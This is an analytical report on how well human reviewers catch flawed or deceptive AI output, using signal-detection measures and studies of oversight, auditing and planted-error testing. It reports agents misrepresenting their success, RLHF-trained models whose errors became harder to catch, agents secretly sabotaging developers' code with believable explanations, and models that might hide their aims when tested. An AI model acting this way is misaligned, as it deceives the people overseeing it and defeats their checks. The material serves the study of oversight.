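The two judges are equally skilled, but either can score 11 points higher than the other, depending on the share of lies. An experiment with half lies and half truths would not show this difference. For this reason, Levine warns that conclusions about accuracy at one base rate don't carry over to another. Levine also reports that making people suspicious improves their accuracy on lies and reduces it on truths by about as much.

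In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the prediction in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. In each experiment, accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest statements, whether people questioned the speaker or only watched.

The model holds H and F fixed when the share of lies changes, but the low-prevalence effect makes that assumption doubtful. If lies became rare, people would probably miss more than 53% of them, while their overall accuracy improved.

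Deceptive outputs can be a small share of what AI agents produce. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Reviewers who believed every report would rarely be severely misled, but they would be a poor safeguard because they would catch none of the misrepresentations.

Laboratory figures may also understate how trusting people are, because an experimenter who asks "Is this person lying?" has already raised the possibility. Levine argues that people otherwise accept what they hear until something triggers suspicion. In many psychology experiments, a research assistant poses as another participant, and real participants almost never suspect it. Levine describes their accuracy at detecting that lie as "near zero, not 54%".

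### A model trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that training for approval can make a language model's errors harder for people to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to earn high predicted ratings.

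The experiment used two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they could consult the passage. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the code.

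Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. They rewarded one using predicted ratings of arguments on this task and the other using predictions of which chatbot answers people generally prefer. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training | Hit rate, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
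|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues call an approved wrong answer a "false positive", which is a miss when flagging is the "yes" response. The miss rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, although the models barely improved at the tasks. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than chance.

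The results don't include a false-alarm rate, but the second row allows a rough estimate. About half of that model's answers were wrong both before and after training, so the overall error rate is roughly the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. That puts the false-alarm rate at about 35% before training and 26% after. With these rates, d′ fell from about 0.5 to 0.1, and c rose from about 0.15 to 0.6. After training, raters approved more of both the right and the wrong answers and could barely tell them apart.

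Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests. But some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters depended more on their tests, and extra effort spent on testing helps little when wrong programs already pass the tests.

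Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare raters of different ability. Ten minutes may be too short to understand a difficult program, and an hour might have restored much of the lost d′.

### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect came from faults in the training setup. During training on the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model didn't have enough text to find the answer. The reward model, which predicted the ratings, didn't receive the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward could favour only answers that sounded plausible.

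The researchers repeated the training with general preferences, a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The choice of model or prompt therefore mattered too.

The criticism is weaker for programming. The software cut short roughly a third of the programming problems, and *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, concedes that it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the effect there. It includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that many companies cut long inputs in the same way and that withholding the passage simulates raters who have no time to read it. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

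The critics have the better case on whether ordinary RLHF would do this. The original report did not mention the missing text, and a developer who noticed it would normally fix it. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with human raters, and their objection does not change the original finding about them. Whatever made the models' errors more convincing, people given 3 or 10 minutes missed more of them. The critics also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behavior has appeared in products trained on user feedback.

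The dispute also clarifies when the effect occurs. The reading model could not find the right answer, and its reward did not depend on anyone checking the answer against the passage. When the model could learn the right answers, training made it more accurate instead. A similar effect could occur when work is too hard for the model and too long for its raters to verify.

### Developers who missed sabotage

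*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) tested whether developers would notice sabotage by the agent they were working with. More than 100 developers each spent about five hours on a coding project with one of four advanced models, which was also pursuing a hidden harmful task. The project imitated ordinary work, so the developers presumably had no special reason to suspect the agent. 94% of them failed to detect the sabotage. Their comments pointed to cursory code review, a believable explanation from the agent and too much trust in it.

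In one condition, a separate safety monitor warned developers about the malicious code. Sabotage succeeded less often, but 56% of developers still accepted the code. It's hard to say how unreasonable they were to accept it without knowing how often the monitor also warned about harmless code, because people learn to dismiss an alarm that is usually wrong.

The developers' 6% hit rate would mean a d′ of about 0.8 if they would have flagged 1% of sound code as sabotage, and a d′ of 0 if they would have flagged 6%.

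### Auditors who expected sabotage

In another 2026 study, reviewers audited machine-learning research code from a benchmark built on nine projects. They knew that each codebase had a 50% chance of containing sabotage that changed the main finding. They had 15 minutes to read the research paper and an hour and 45 minutes to examine the code. They also received an AI model's audit and relied heavily on AI to understand the code.

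Each auditor estimated the probability of sabotage, from 0% to 100%. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.77 for the best AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the equal-spread assumption, these correspond to d′ values of about 0.66 and 1.04. The auditors were over-suspicious, with most estimates above 50%. Real research code contains bugs and odd choices that look like sabotage, and auditors often found something strange but could not tell whether it was deliberate.

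Besides suspecting the right codebase, the auditors had to work out how to repair it. When there was sabotage, their first suggested repair was correct 38% of the time, and one of their top five was correct 54% of the time. The best model did about as well, at 42% and 53%.

The AUC may understate how well individual auditors could tell sabotaged code from sound code, because it pools their answers and some auditors gave generally higher estimates than others. For example, an auditor who says 60% for sound code and 80% for sabotaged code separates the two perfectly, as does one who says 20% and 40%. Their pooled answers do not, because the first auditor's 60% for sound code exceeds the second's 40% for sabotaged code.

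### Expectation, task or skill

A difference in expectation could in theory explain the whole contrast. Suppose the developers could distinguish sabotaged from sound code as well as the auditors, with a d′ of 0.66. If they trusted the agent and had a c of about 1.9, they would catch 6% of sabotage and wrongly flag about 1% of sound code. If they expected sabotage and had a c of −0.3, they would catch 74% and wrongly flag 49%.

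The developers' comments about trust fit this explanation, as does Levine's claim that people believe others by default. But the monitor's warnings gave developers a specific reason to be suspicious, and more than half still accepted the code. Either the warnings did not make them suspicious enough, or they examined the code and could not see the problem.

The task probably mattered as well. The auditors' only job was to look for sabotage in one codebase for two hours, whereas the developers were building something, and reviewing the agent's code took time away from that. Cursory review is partly a failure to look, so it lowers the hit rate just as leaving files unread does. Being told to expect sabotage would also change how much code people read, so the effects of expectation and task are hard to separate. The kind of sabotage also differed, since developers had to notice malicious code,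 while auditors had to decide whether a questionable research choice was dishonest.

There is less evidence that skill explains the gap. Neither result compares novices with experts on the same sabotage, and the auditors had AI help, which makes their own ability hard to measure. But their modest AUC suggests that suspicion, time and AI help together are not enough when reviewers can't tell a deliberate flaw from an ordinary one.

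These studies also don't isolate the effect of deception. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 39% of silent defects that no one had tried to hide, far more than the 6%, but their tasks were short and they knew that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. A fair comparison would give the same reviewers accidental and deliberate flaws of equal severity, and tell a randomly chosen half of the reviewers to expect deception.

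An alert expert can be very good at catching sabotage that a model doesn't hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but didn't train them to conceal it. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours and reports from an automated auditing agent to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which coin tosses would do about 3% of the time.

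The automated agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging over about 2,100 of them obscured the evidence. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. He needed only a few clear examples to identify a saboteur, whereas the research auditors had to interpret ambiguous choices in a single codebase. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the audit could be much harder if a model hid its aims or behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

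## Choosing reviewers, review time and the order of checks

An organisation often can't make flaws easier to see, but it can choose who looks for them, how long they look and who has the final say. We can compare these choices using the workload from the first section, where 100 of 10,000 outputs are flawed. Reviewer B catches 50 of the flaws (50%) and raises 495 false alarms (5% of the sound outputs).

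### Two reviewers

Suppose a second reviewer with the same two rates also checks everything, and either of them can stop an output. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss a flaw 25% of the time, so together they catch 75 flaws. They both pass a sound output about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), which leaves about 965 false alarms. The second reviewer therefore adds about 19 false alarms for each extra flaw caught. That is still better than asking B to flag outputs more readily, because B alone would have to raise about 1,640 false alarms to catch 75 flaws.

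The pair does better still if both reviewers rate how suspicious each output looks and the organisation flags the outputs with the highest average rating. They catch 75 flaws when the cut-off is set to produce 495 false alarms, as many as B raised alone. Flagging every output that either reviewer flags produces about twice as many false alarms for the same number of catches.

Averaging two reviewers' suspicion ratings works better than letting either one flag an output, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how suspicious each reviewer was. The either-may-flag rule passes an output that both reviewers find fairly suspicious if neither quite reaches their cut-off. It also stops a sound output if one reviewer misreads it, even when the other sees nothing wrong. Averaging tends to get both cases right.

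The size of the gain depends on how far reviewers share their mistakes. Let each reviewer's impressions have a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between two reviewers' random errors. Averaging n reviewers leaves the gap between flawed and sound outputs at d′, but shrinks the variance of the noise from 1 to [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Dividing the gap by the new standard deviation gives:

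pooled d′ = d′ × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

Two reviewers with unrelated errors have a combined d′ √2 times that of one reviewer, 2.33 instead of 1.65. The table shows how many of the 100 flaws a group catches when its false alarms are fixed at 495.

| Reviewers | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 60 | 54 |
| 5 | 98 | 68 | 56 |

The pooled d′ never exceeds a single reviewer's d′ divided by √ρ, however many reviewers join. With ρ at 0.5, a thousand reviewers would catch about 75 flaws, no more than two reviewers with unrelated errors would catch. Two good reviewers will agree on most outputs because both are usually right, and this does no harm. Errors they share are the problem, and these are likely if the reviewers trained together or work from the same checklist.

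Reviewers who use the same AI assistant are also likely to share errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people corrected fewer of a model's mistakes when they had its help. If two reviewers both rely on the same model, its mistakes appear in both sets of ratings, and averaging can't remove them.

People may not allow for this overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent evidence even though it rests partly on facts the person has already used. Suppose a physician starts from even odds and concludes from a blood test that a disease is 80% likely, and an AI using the same test also estimates 80%. Treating the two estimates as independent would raise the probability to 94%, although the physician has learned nothing new. Anyone who counts two reports from the same assistant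 as two opinions makes the same mistake. In the model, the advice still helps despite this mistake if the overlap is small. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With a large overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. These results are mathematical and still need testing on real reviewers.

A plain average also works well only if the reviewers are about equally skilled. In the fingerprint test by Robson and colleagues, experts had a d′ of about 1.9 and novices 0.5. Giving an expert and a novice equal weight would produce a d′ of (1.9 + 0.5)/√2, or about 1.7, which is worse than the expert alone. Weighting each person's rating by their d′ would raise the result to just under 2.0, too small a gain over the expert alone to justify the novice's time.

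*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle". The second reviewer can confirm or challenge the first reviewer's decision (in sequence), or each can judge without knowing what the other decided (in parallel). Under the formula, working in parallel is better, because a reviewer who has seen "approved" on an output is more likely to repeat the first reviewer's mistake. In the heart-recording trial, judging before seeing the AI's advice brought no benefit, but those physicians could still abandon their own correct answers once they saw it. Reviewers working in parallel cannot do this if someone else combines their verdicts.

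### A lenient first pass

Reviewing every output in full twice is expensive. It is cheaper to have one reviewer, or a program, pick out the suspicious outputs for an expert. Suppose Reviewer B does the first pass and the expert's errors are unrelated to B's. The expert has a d′ of 3 and a cut-off that catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 4.3% of sound outputs.

| Arrangement | Outputs the expert reads | Flaws caught | False alarms |
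|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads everything | 10,000 | 90 | about 425 |
| B first, at B's usual cut-off | 545 | 45 | about 20 |
| B first, lenient enough to pass on 90% of flaws | about 3,640 | 81 | about 150 |

A first pass at B's usual cut-off misses half of the flaws, and the expert never sees them. The first reviewer should therefore flag outputs far more readily than they would if their verdict were final. With a lenient first pass, the expert does about a third of the reading and still catches 81 flaws. Of the outputs that reach the expert, 2.5% are flawed instead of 1%, which should slightly weaken the low-prevalence effect.

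The first reviewer needs to know that a flag only means "worth a second look". A reviewer who gets complaints about false alarms will gradually return to a strict cut-off. The expert's workload will then fall, which will look like progress even though more errors may be getting through.

### A few long reviews or many short ones

Suppose B's two rates come from spending four minutes on each output, but the organisation only has time for an average of one minute per output. B could spend four minutes on each of 2,500 randomly chosen outputs, 25 of them flawed, or one minute on each of the 10,000. If d′ grows with the square root of time, as in the simplest model of evidence-gathering, cutting the time from four minutes to one halves d′ to 0.82. Which plan catches more flaws depends on how many false alarms the organisation will accept.

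| False alarms accepted | Flaws caught, 2,500 long reviews | Flaws caught, 10,000 short reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 124 | 12 | 8 |
| 495 | 20 | 21 |
| 1,980 | 25 | 49 |

Long reviews are better when false alarms do serious harm, because a hasty reviewer can avoid false alarms only by passing almost everything. But long reviews leave time for fewer outputs, and a person who reads a quarter of the outputs can catch at most about a quarter of the flaws, so short reviews are better when false alarms do little harm.

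The kind of flaw matters at least as much. Fingerprint experts learned a great deal in the first two seconds, which favours short reviews. But a programmer who has to design and run a test to expose a defect may learn nothing in one minute, which would make short reviews worthless.

Random selection also wastes reviewers' time if some outputs are known to be riskier. The European Union report on oversight recommends reviewing a larger share of high-risk and low-confidence decisions. It also notes that people usually review samples after the decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened, and that sampling doesn't protect people whose cases aren't selected. Sampling is better suited to approving refunds than to approving commands that delete data. A small random sample is still useful in either case because it shows how common flaws are among outputs nobody would have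 thought to check.

### Fewer decisions, with stated costs

An organisation can also ask people to approve fewer things. Suppose technical limits ensure that 9,000 of the 10,000 outputs can do little damage, and these go through without review, including 10 that are flawed. B now checks 1,000 outputs, 90 of them flawed, and has ten times as long for each. Even without the extra time, the higher base rate of flaws lowers B's best criterion from 2.8 to 1.4, if misses and false alarms are equally bad. B would then catch 25 of the remaining 90 flaws, compared with 2 of the original 100 at the old criterion.

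Claude Code's users seem to behave this way, since they reject the agent's plans far more often than its permission prompts. If the sorting rule wrongly classifies outputs that can do damage as safe, they will be among the 9,000 that no one reviews.

For the outputs that people do check, "be vigilant" is a poor instruction because it doesn't say how many false alarms a caught flaw is worth. B's measured rates imply an answer. With d′ at 1.65 and c at 0.82, B flags an output only when the likelihood ratio β is above about 3.9. At a 1% base rate, that threshold is best if a miss is about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. If the organisation thinks a miss is 100 times as bad, B should lower c to about 0, which would catch 80 flaws and raise about 2,050 false alarms. A manager who sees those figures might decide that 2,050 false alarms are too many, which would be useful to know before blaming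 B for the misses.

The European Union report suggests telling reviewers which error matters more. Wrongly blocking a bank payment annoys a customer, while missing a breast cancer can kill a patient. Telling reviewers only which error is worse is better than nothing, but also saying how many times worse it is lets reviewers and managers check whether they agree.

The stated consequences of errors also have to match the ones that reviewers experience. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many processed notices without a proper check. Under such targets, a false alarm slows the reviewer down and a miss has no consequences for them, whatever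 the written instructions. People follow the optimal criterion only loosely even when the rewards are clear, so an organisation would still need to measure what its reviewers do.

### A display that made people faster and surer

Better tools for reading an AI's work might raise d′ without more reviewers or more time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in three studies at Microsoft and the University of Washington, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its steps and screenshots.

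In the first study, people often overlooked small errors in such a log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The agent's most common error was estimating a youth price it could not find, and only half of the people whose agent did this noticed.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught the smallest share of wrong answers, 39%, with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the largest, 65%, with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

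The third study compared a copy of the existing display with a new one that included the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
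| Confidence when they caught an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful gain in accuracy. Their published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole difference in accuracy is that participants rejected two correct answers with the existing display and none with the new one. After the usual correction, d′ appears to rise from 1.4 to 2.2, but two verdicts are far too few to support that. The time saving is also uncertain, since its confidence interval includes zero.

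The rise in confidence is the most worrying result. With the new display, people who missed an error were more confident than people who caught one. Averaging confidence ratings across such reviewers would give extra weight to the wrong verdicts. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. A display that marked only independently confirmed requirements might do better, but someone would have to check each requirement.

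Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so the figure of 13 out of 24 may be optimistic.

### What the law and a research framework ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

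These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product-safety law. It cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

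Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate or limit on false alarms. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that reviewers read a warning about automation bias, but only an experiment can show whether the warning changed their d′ or criterion.

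The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Since either person can block the identification, this is the either-may-flag rule, which catches 75 of the 100 flaws in the running case if the two people's errors are unrelated. Two officers who look at the same screen and talk it over would therefore lose much of the benefit. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate.

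In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for designing oversight that also treats monitoring as signal detection. They ask whether the information that would reveal a problem is available to overseers, whether overseers notice it, and whether overseers interpret it correctly. These questions help find the cause of a low hit rate. For example, if a reviewer's screen doesn't show the relevant file, more training won't help. Once a problem is detected, a successful intervention requires someone with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time left.

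The framework also divides oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers check single outputs, systemic overseers watch how the AI performs over many outputs, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. The heart-recording trial shows why the systemic layer is needed. Physicians judged the AI's labels one at a time, and few noticed that the AI was getting worse. Someone tracking how often they overrode the labels could have seen more of the decline.

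Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case revealed that each of two overseers might leave the responsibility to the other, which can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If knowing about a colleague lowers each person's hit rate from 50% to 30%, the pair catches 51% of flaws, about the same as one person who feels responsible. The four cases show that the template helps people think through a design, but nobody has yet tested whether less harm gets through when it is used.

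### When a classifier should do the routine checks

The argument for automating routine checks is that people do them badly. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands that professional testers approved. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note the irony in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that organisations often adopt AI to overcome human imperfections and then appoint the same imperfect humans to supervise it. In Amin and colleagues' model, letting the AI decide alone eventually becomes the best arrangement if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

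A person who rereads everything a good classifier passes adds little. Suppose a classifier stops 90 of the 100 flawed outputs and 2% of the sound ones. About 9,700 outputs pass, including 10 flawed ones. Reviewer B would catch 5 of those 10 and raise about 485 false alarms. Because flaws would be so rare, B would probably need even stronger evidence before flagging an output.

B could instead review the 288 outputs that the classifier stopped, 90 of which are flawed. At the usual cut-off, though, B would release 45 of the flawed outputs that the classifier had caught. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, B should release an output only when it looks clearly harmless. B would then release about 91 of the 198 sound outputs and about 4 of the flawed ones.

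Giving routine checks to a classifier makes sense when people can define the flaw, label enough examples to measure both of the classifier's rates, and expect future flaws to resemble those examples. The classifier's mistakes should also differ from those of the AI it checks. The formula for pooled reviewers applies here, so a model that checks work from a near-copy of itself may miss the flaws that matter.

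The case for human reviewers is stronger where these conditions fail. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that humans are better at judging unusual cases and at applying ethical and social norms. Deception is another reason to use human reviewers, because language models can reword lies to get them past a fixed classifier. Humans can be fooled too, but they can consult a document or colleague that the deceiver did not plan for.

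A compromise is to send people only the cases where the AI is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set with one answer is accepted automatically, and a person chooses when there are several. On some tasks this made the joint decisions more accurate. The method can't catch confident mistakes, such as the unsafe robot plans that Claude Sonnet approved every time, so people should also check a random sample of the confident cases.

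Human review is worthwhile only if the reviewer can make a difference. Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for this: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions (including the ability to stay attentive), and intentions that fit the role. The Robodebt staff could override the system, but their targets worked against the intentions their role required. A programmer who faces a long run of harmless prompts will struggle to stay attentive. If an organisation can't meet these conditions, the reviewer mostly serves as someone to blame, and the organisation would do better to restrict what the AI can do.

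## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers stop flawed outputs by adding flawed outputs of its own to their work. This is a form of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, but here they are testing the reviewers. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea back to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often proposed something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

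### Fictional threats in real luggage

At many airports, *threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A security screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the system planted it. If so, the screener checks the image again without the added picture. If not, staff inspect the bag further.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9% of images. To see whether the scores reflected stable differences between screeners, they split each screener's results into two random halves and correlated the halves. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no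 random error, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took 214 planted threats on average.

The test became less informative as scores rose. Once the average hit rate passed 90%, most screeners scored near the top. The number of planted threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the pictures, but the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

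The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. Planted threats are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but screeners caught a larger share of them than of the real items.

One likely reason is that many planted threats look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images containing planted threats and considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays but only 8% for images of bags.

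The airport's system also had no usable false-alarm rate, because it counted every bag that screeners rejected, including many with oversized bottles of liquid. The researchers therefore could not calculate d′ or c.

### Hidden tests in a crime laboratory

In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping invented cases into its analysts' ordinary work. In a press release, the center (2016) contrasted this with the usual proficiency tests, which analysts know they are taking. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe the program in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. A quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, prepares most of the evidence and submits it under real police case numbers and invented names. By 2018 it aimed to make these cases 5% of each section's workload. By the end of that year analysts had completed 901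 of the invented cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) shows that examiners can perform "satisfactorily" without always giving the right answer. In 51 hidden test cases, examiners never matched bullets or cartridge cases from different guns and never excluded a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" on 106 of 143 comparisons between different guns (74%) and on 119 of 386 comparisons from the same gun (31%). The laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer if the evidence justifies it, and it had deliberately made many items difficult.

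There is some evidence that people do worse when they don't know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study that sent laboratories both announced and disguised samples. The laboratories made more errors of both kinds on the disguised ones, though laboratory instruments have improved since.

Hidden tests also cover steps that announced tests leave out. In one invented drug case, both the supervisor and the analyst overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work on the packaging. The laboratory then added another check for such requests.

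### Building a test for AI output

A company that wants to test the people who review its coding agent's changes should start from a list of the agent's real failures, sorted by type and severity. The list should include flaws found only after release, because a test built only from flaws that reviewers caught will be too easy. The agent's own flawed outputs make better test items than sound outputs with an error added by hand, because the edit may not match the agent's style. Deceptive outputs, such as a false report that all tests passed, need their own category.

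The hit rate in a test depends on the mix of planted flaws. If reviewers catch 80% of obvious flaws and 30% of subtle ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives a hit rate of 55%. But if four in five of the agent's real flaws are subtle, reviewers would catch only 40% of the real flaws (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%). The company can plant equal numbers to measure the hit rate for each kind well, then weight the results by how common each kind is in the agent's real work.

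A test needs sound items as much as flawed ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes a Houston programme that used 89 samples without alcohol and 228 with alcohol at five concentrations. In a stream of AI output, the ordinary outputs can serve as the sound items, but some will be flawed, so some flags on them will be correct. If 10% of ordinary outputs are flawed, Reviewer B from the first section flags 9.5% of all ordinary outputs. Counting all of those flags as false alarms would lower B's calculated d′ from 1.65 to about 1.3, so someone has to check the flagged outputs and remove the correct flags from the count.

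The planted errors should arrive at random times. The company should record how long reviewers spend on each item and which files they open. It can then calculate d′ and c for each group of reviewers, using an answer key that meets the standards forensic tests require.

### How many planted errors are enough

To estimate a hit rate H to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

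n = 1.96² × H × (1 − H) / E²

planted errors. For a hit rate of 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 96. If planted errors make up 1% of the work, reviewers have to get through 9,600 outputs.

| Aim | Planted errors | Outputs reviewed, at 1% planted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 50% hit rate to within 10 points | 96 | 9,600 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 384 | 38,400 |
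| Have an 80% chance of detecting that one group catches 60% and another 50% | 385 per group | 77,000 in total |
| Show that the miss rate is below 1%, if reviewers miss nothing | 300 | 30,000 |

The last row follows from the chance of seeing no misses in n trials. If the true miss rate is m, that chance is (1 − m)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when m is about 3/n. A reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors could therefore still have a true miss rate of up to about 10%. In the Houston firearms results, examiners gave a definite answer on only 37 comparisons between different guns. All 37 were right, but by the same rule, false matches could still make up as much as 8% of such answers in the long run, or more, because comparisons within one case aren't independent.

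For d′, the number of sound items counts too. With n₁ flawed and n₂ sound items, the square of its standard error is roughly

H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₂ φ(z(F))²]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For Reviewer B, 96 planted errors and 96 sound outputs give a standard error of 0.25. With 1,000 sound outputs it falls to 0.14. The standard error of c is half as large in each case.

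Small tests often produce a hit rate of exactly 0% or 100%, which needs correcting before anyone can calculate d′. A common alternative to the correction in the first section adds half a catch to a score of zero or subtracts half a catch from a perfect score, so 0% becomes 1/(2n) and 100% becomes 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of planted errors. Suppose a group catches every planted error and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs. With 20 planted errors, the corrected hit rate is 97.5% and d′ is 3.6. With 200, the corrected hit rate is 99.75% and d′ is about 4.5. The group looks more skilled only because the test was longer. A lower limit is more informative. By the 3/n rule, 20 catches out of 20 suggest a hit rate of at least 85%, and therefore a d′ of at least 2.7.

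Pooling a group's counts usually avoids extreme rates, but the pooled d′ will be somewhat too low if the members use very different criteria.

### Planting changes the criterion

The main difficulty with planting errors is that people flag outputs more readily when errors are more common. Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs are flawed and the company replaces another 1% with planted errors, raising the base rate to about 2%. By the formula for the optimal criterion, c = ln β / d′, Reviewer B's best c falls by 0.42. If B makes that adjustment in full, the hit rate rises from 50% to 66% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 11%. The company would then measure a hit rate of 66%, although B would catch only 50% of flaws without the planted errors.

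How much this matters depends on how common natural flaws are.

| Outputs flawed before planting | After planting 1% | Fall in B's best c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.42 |
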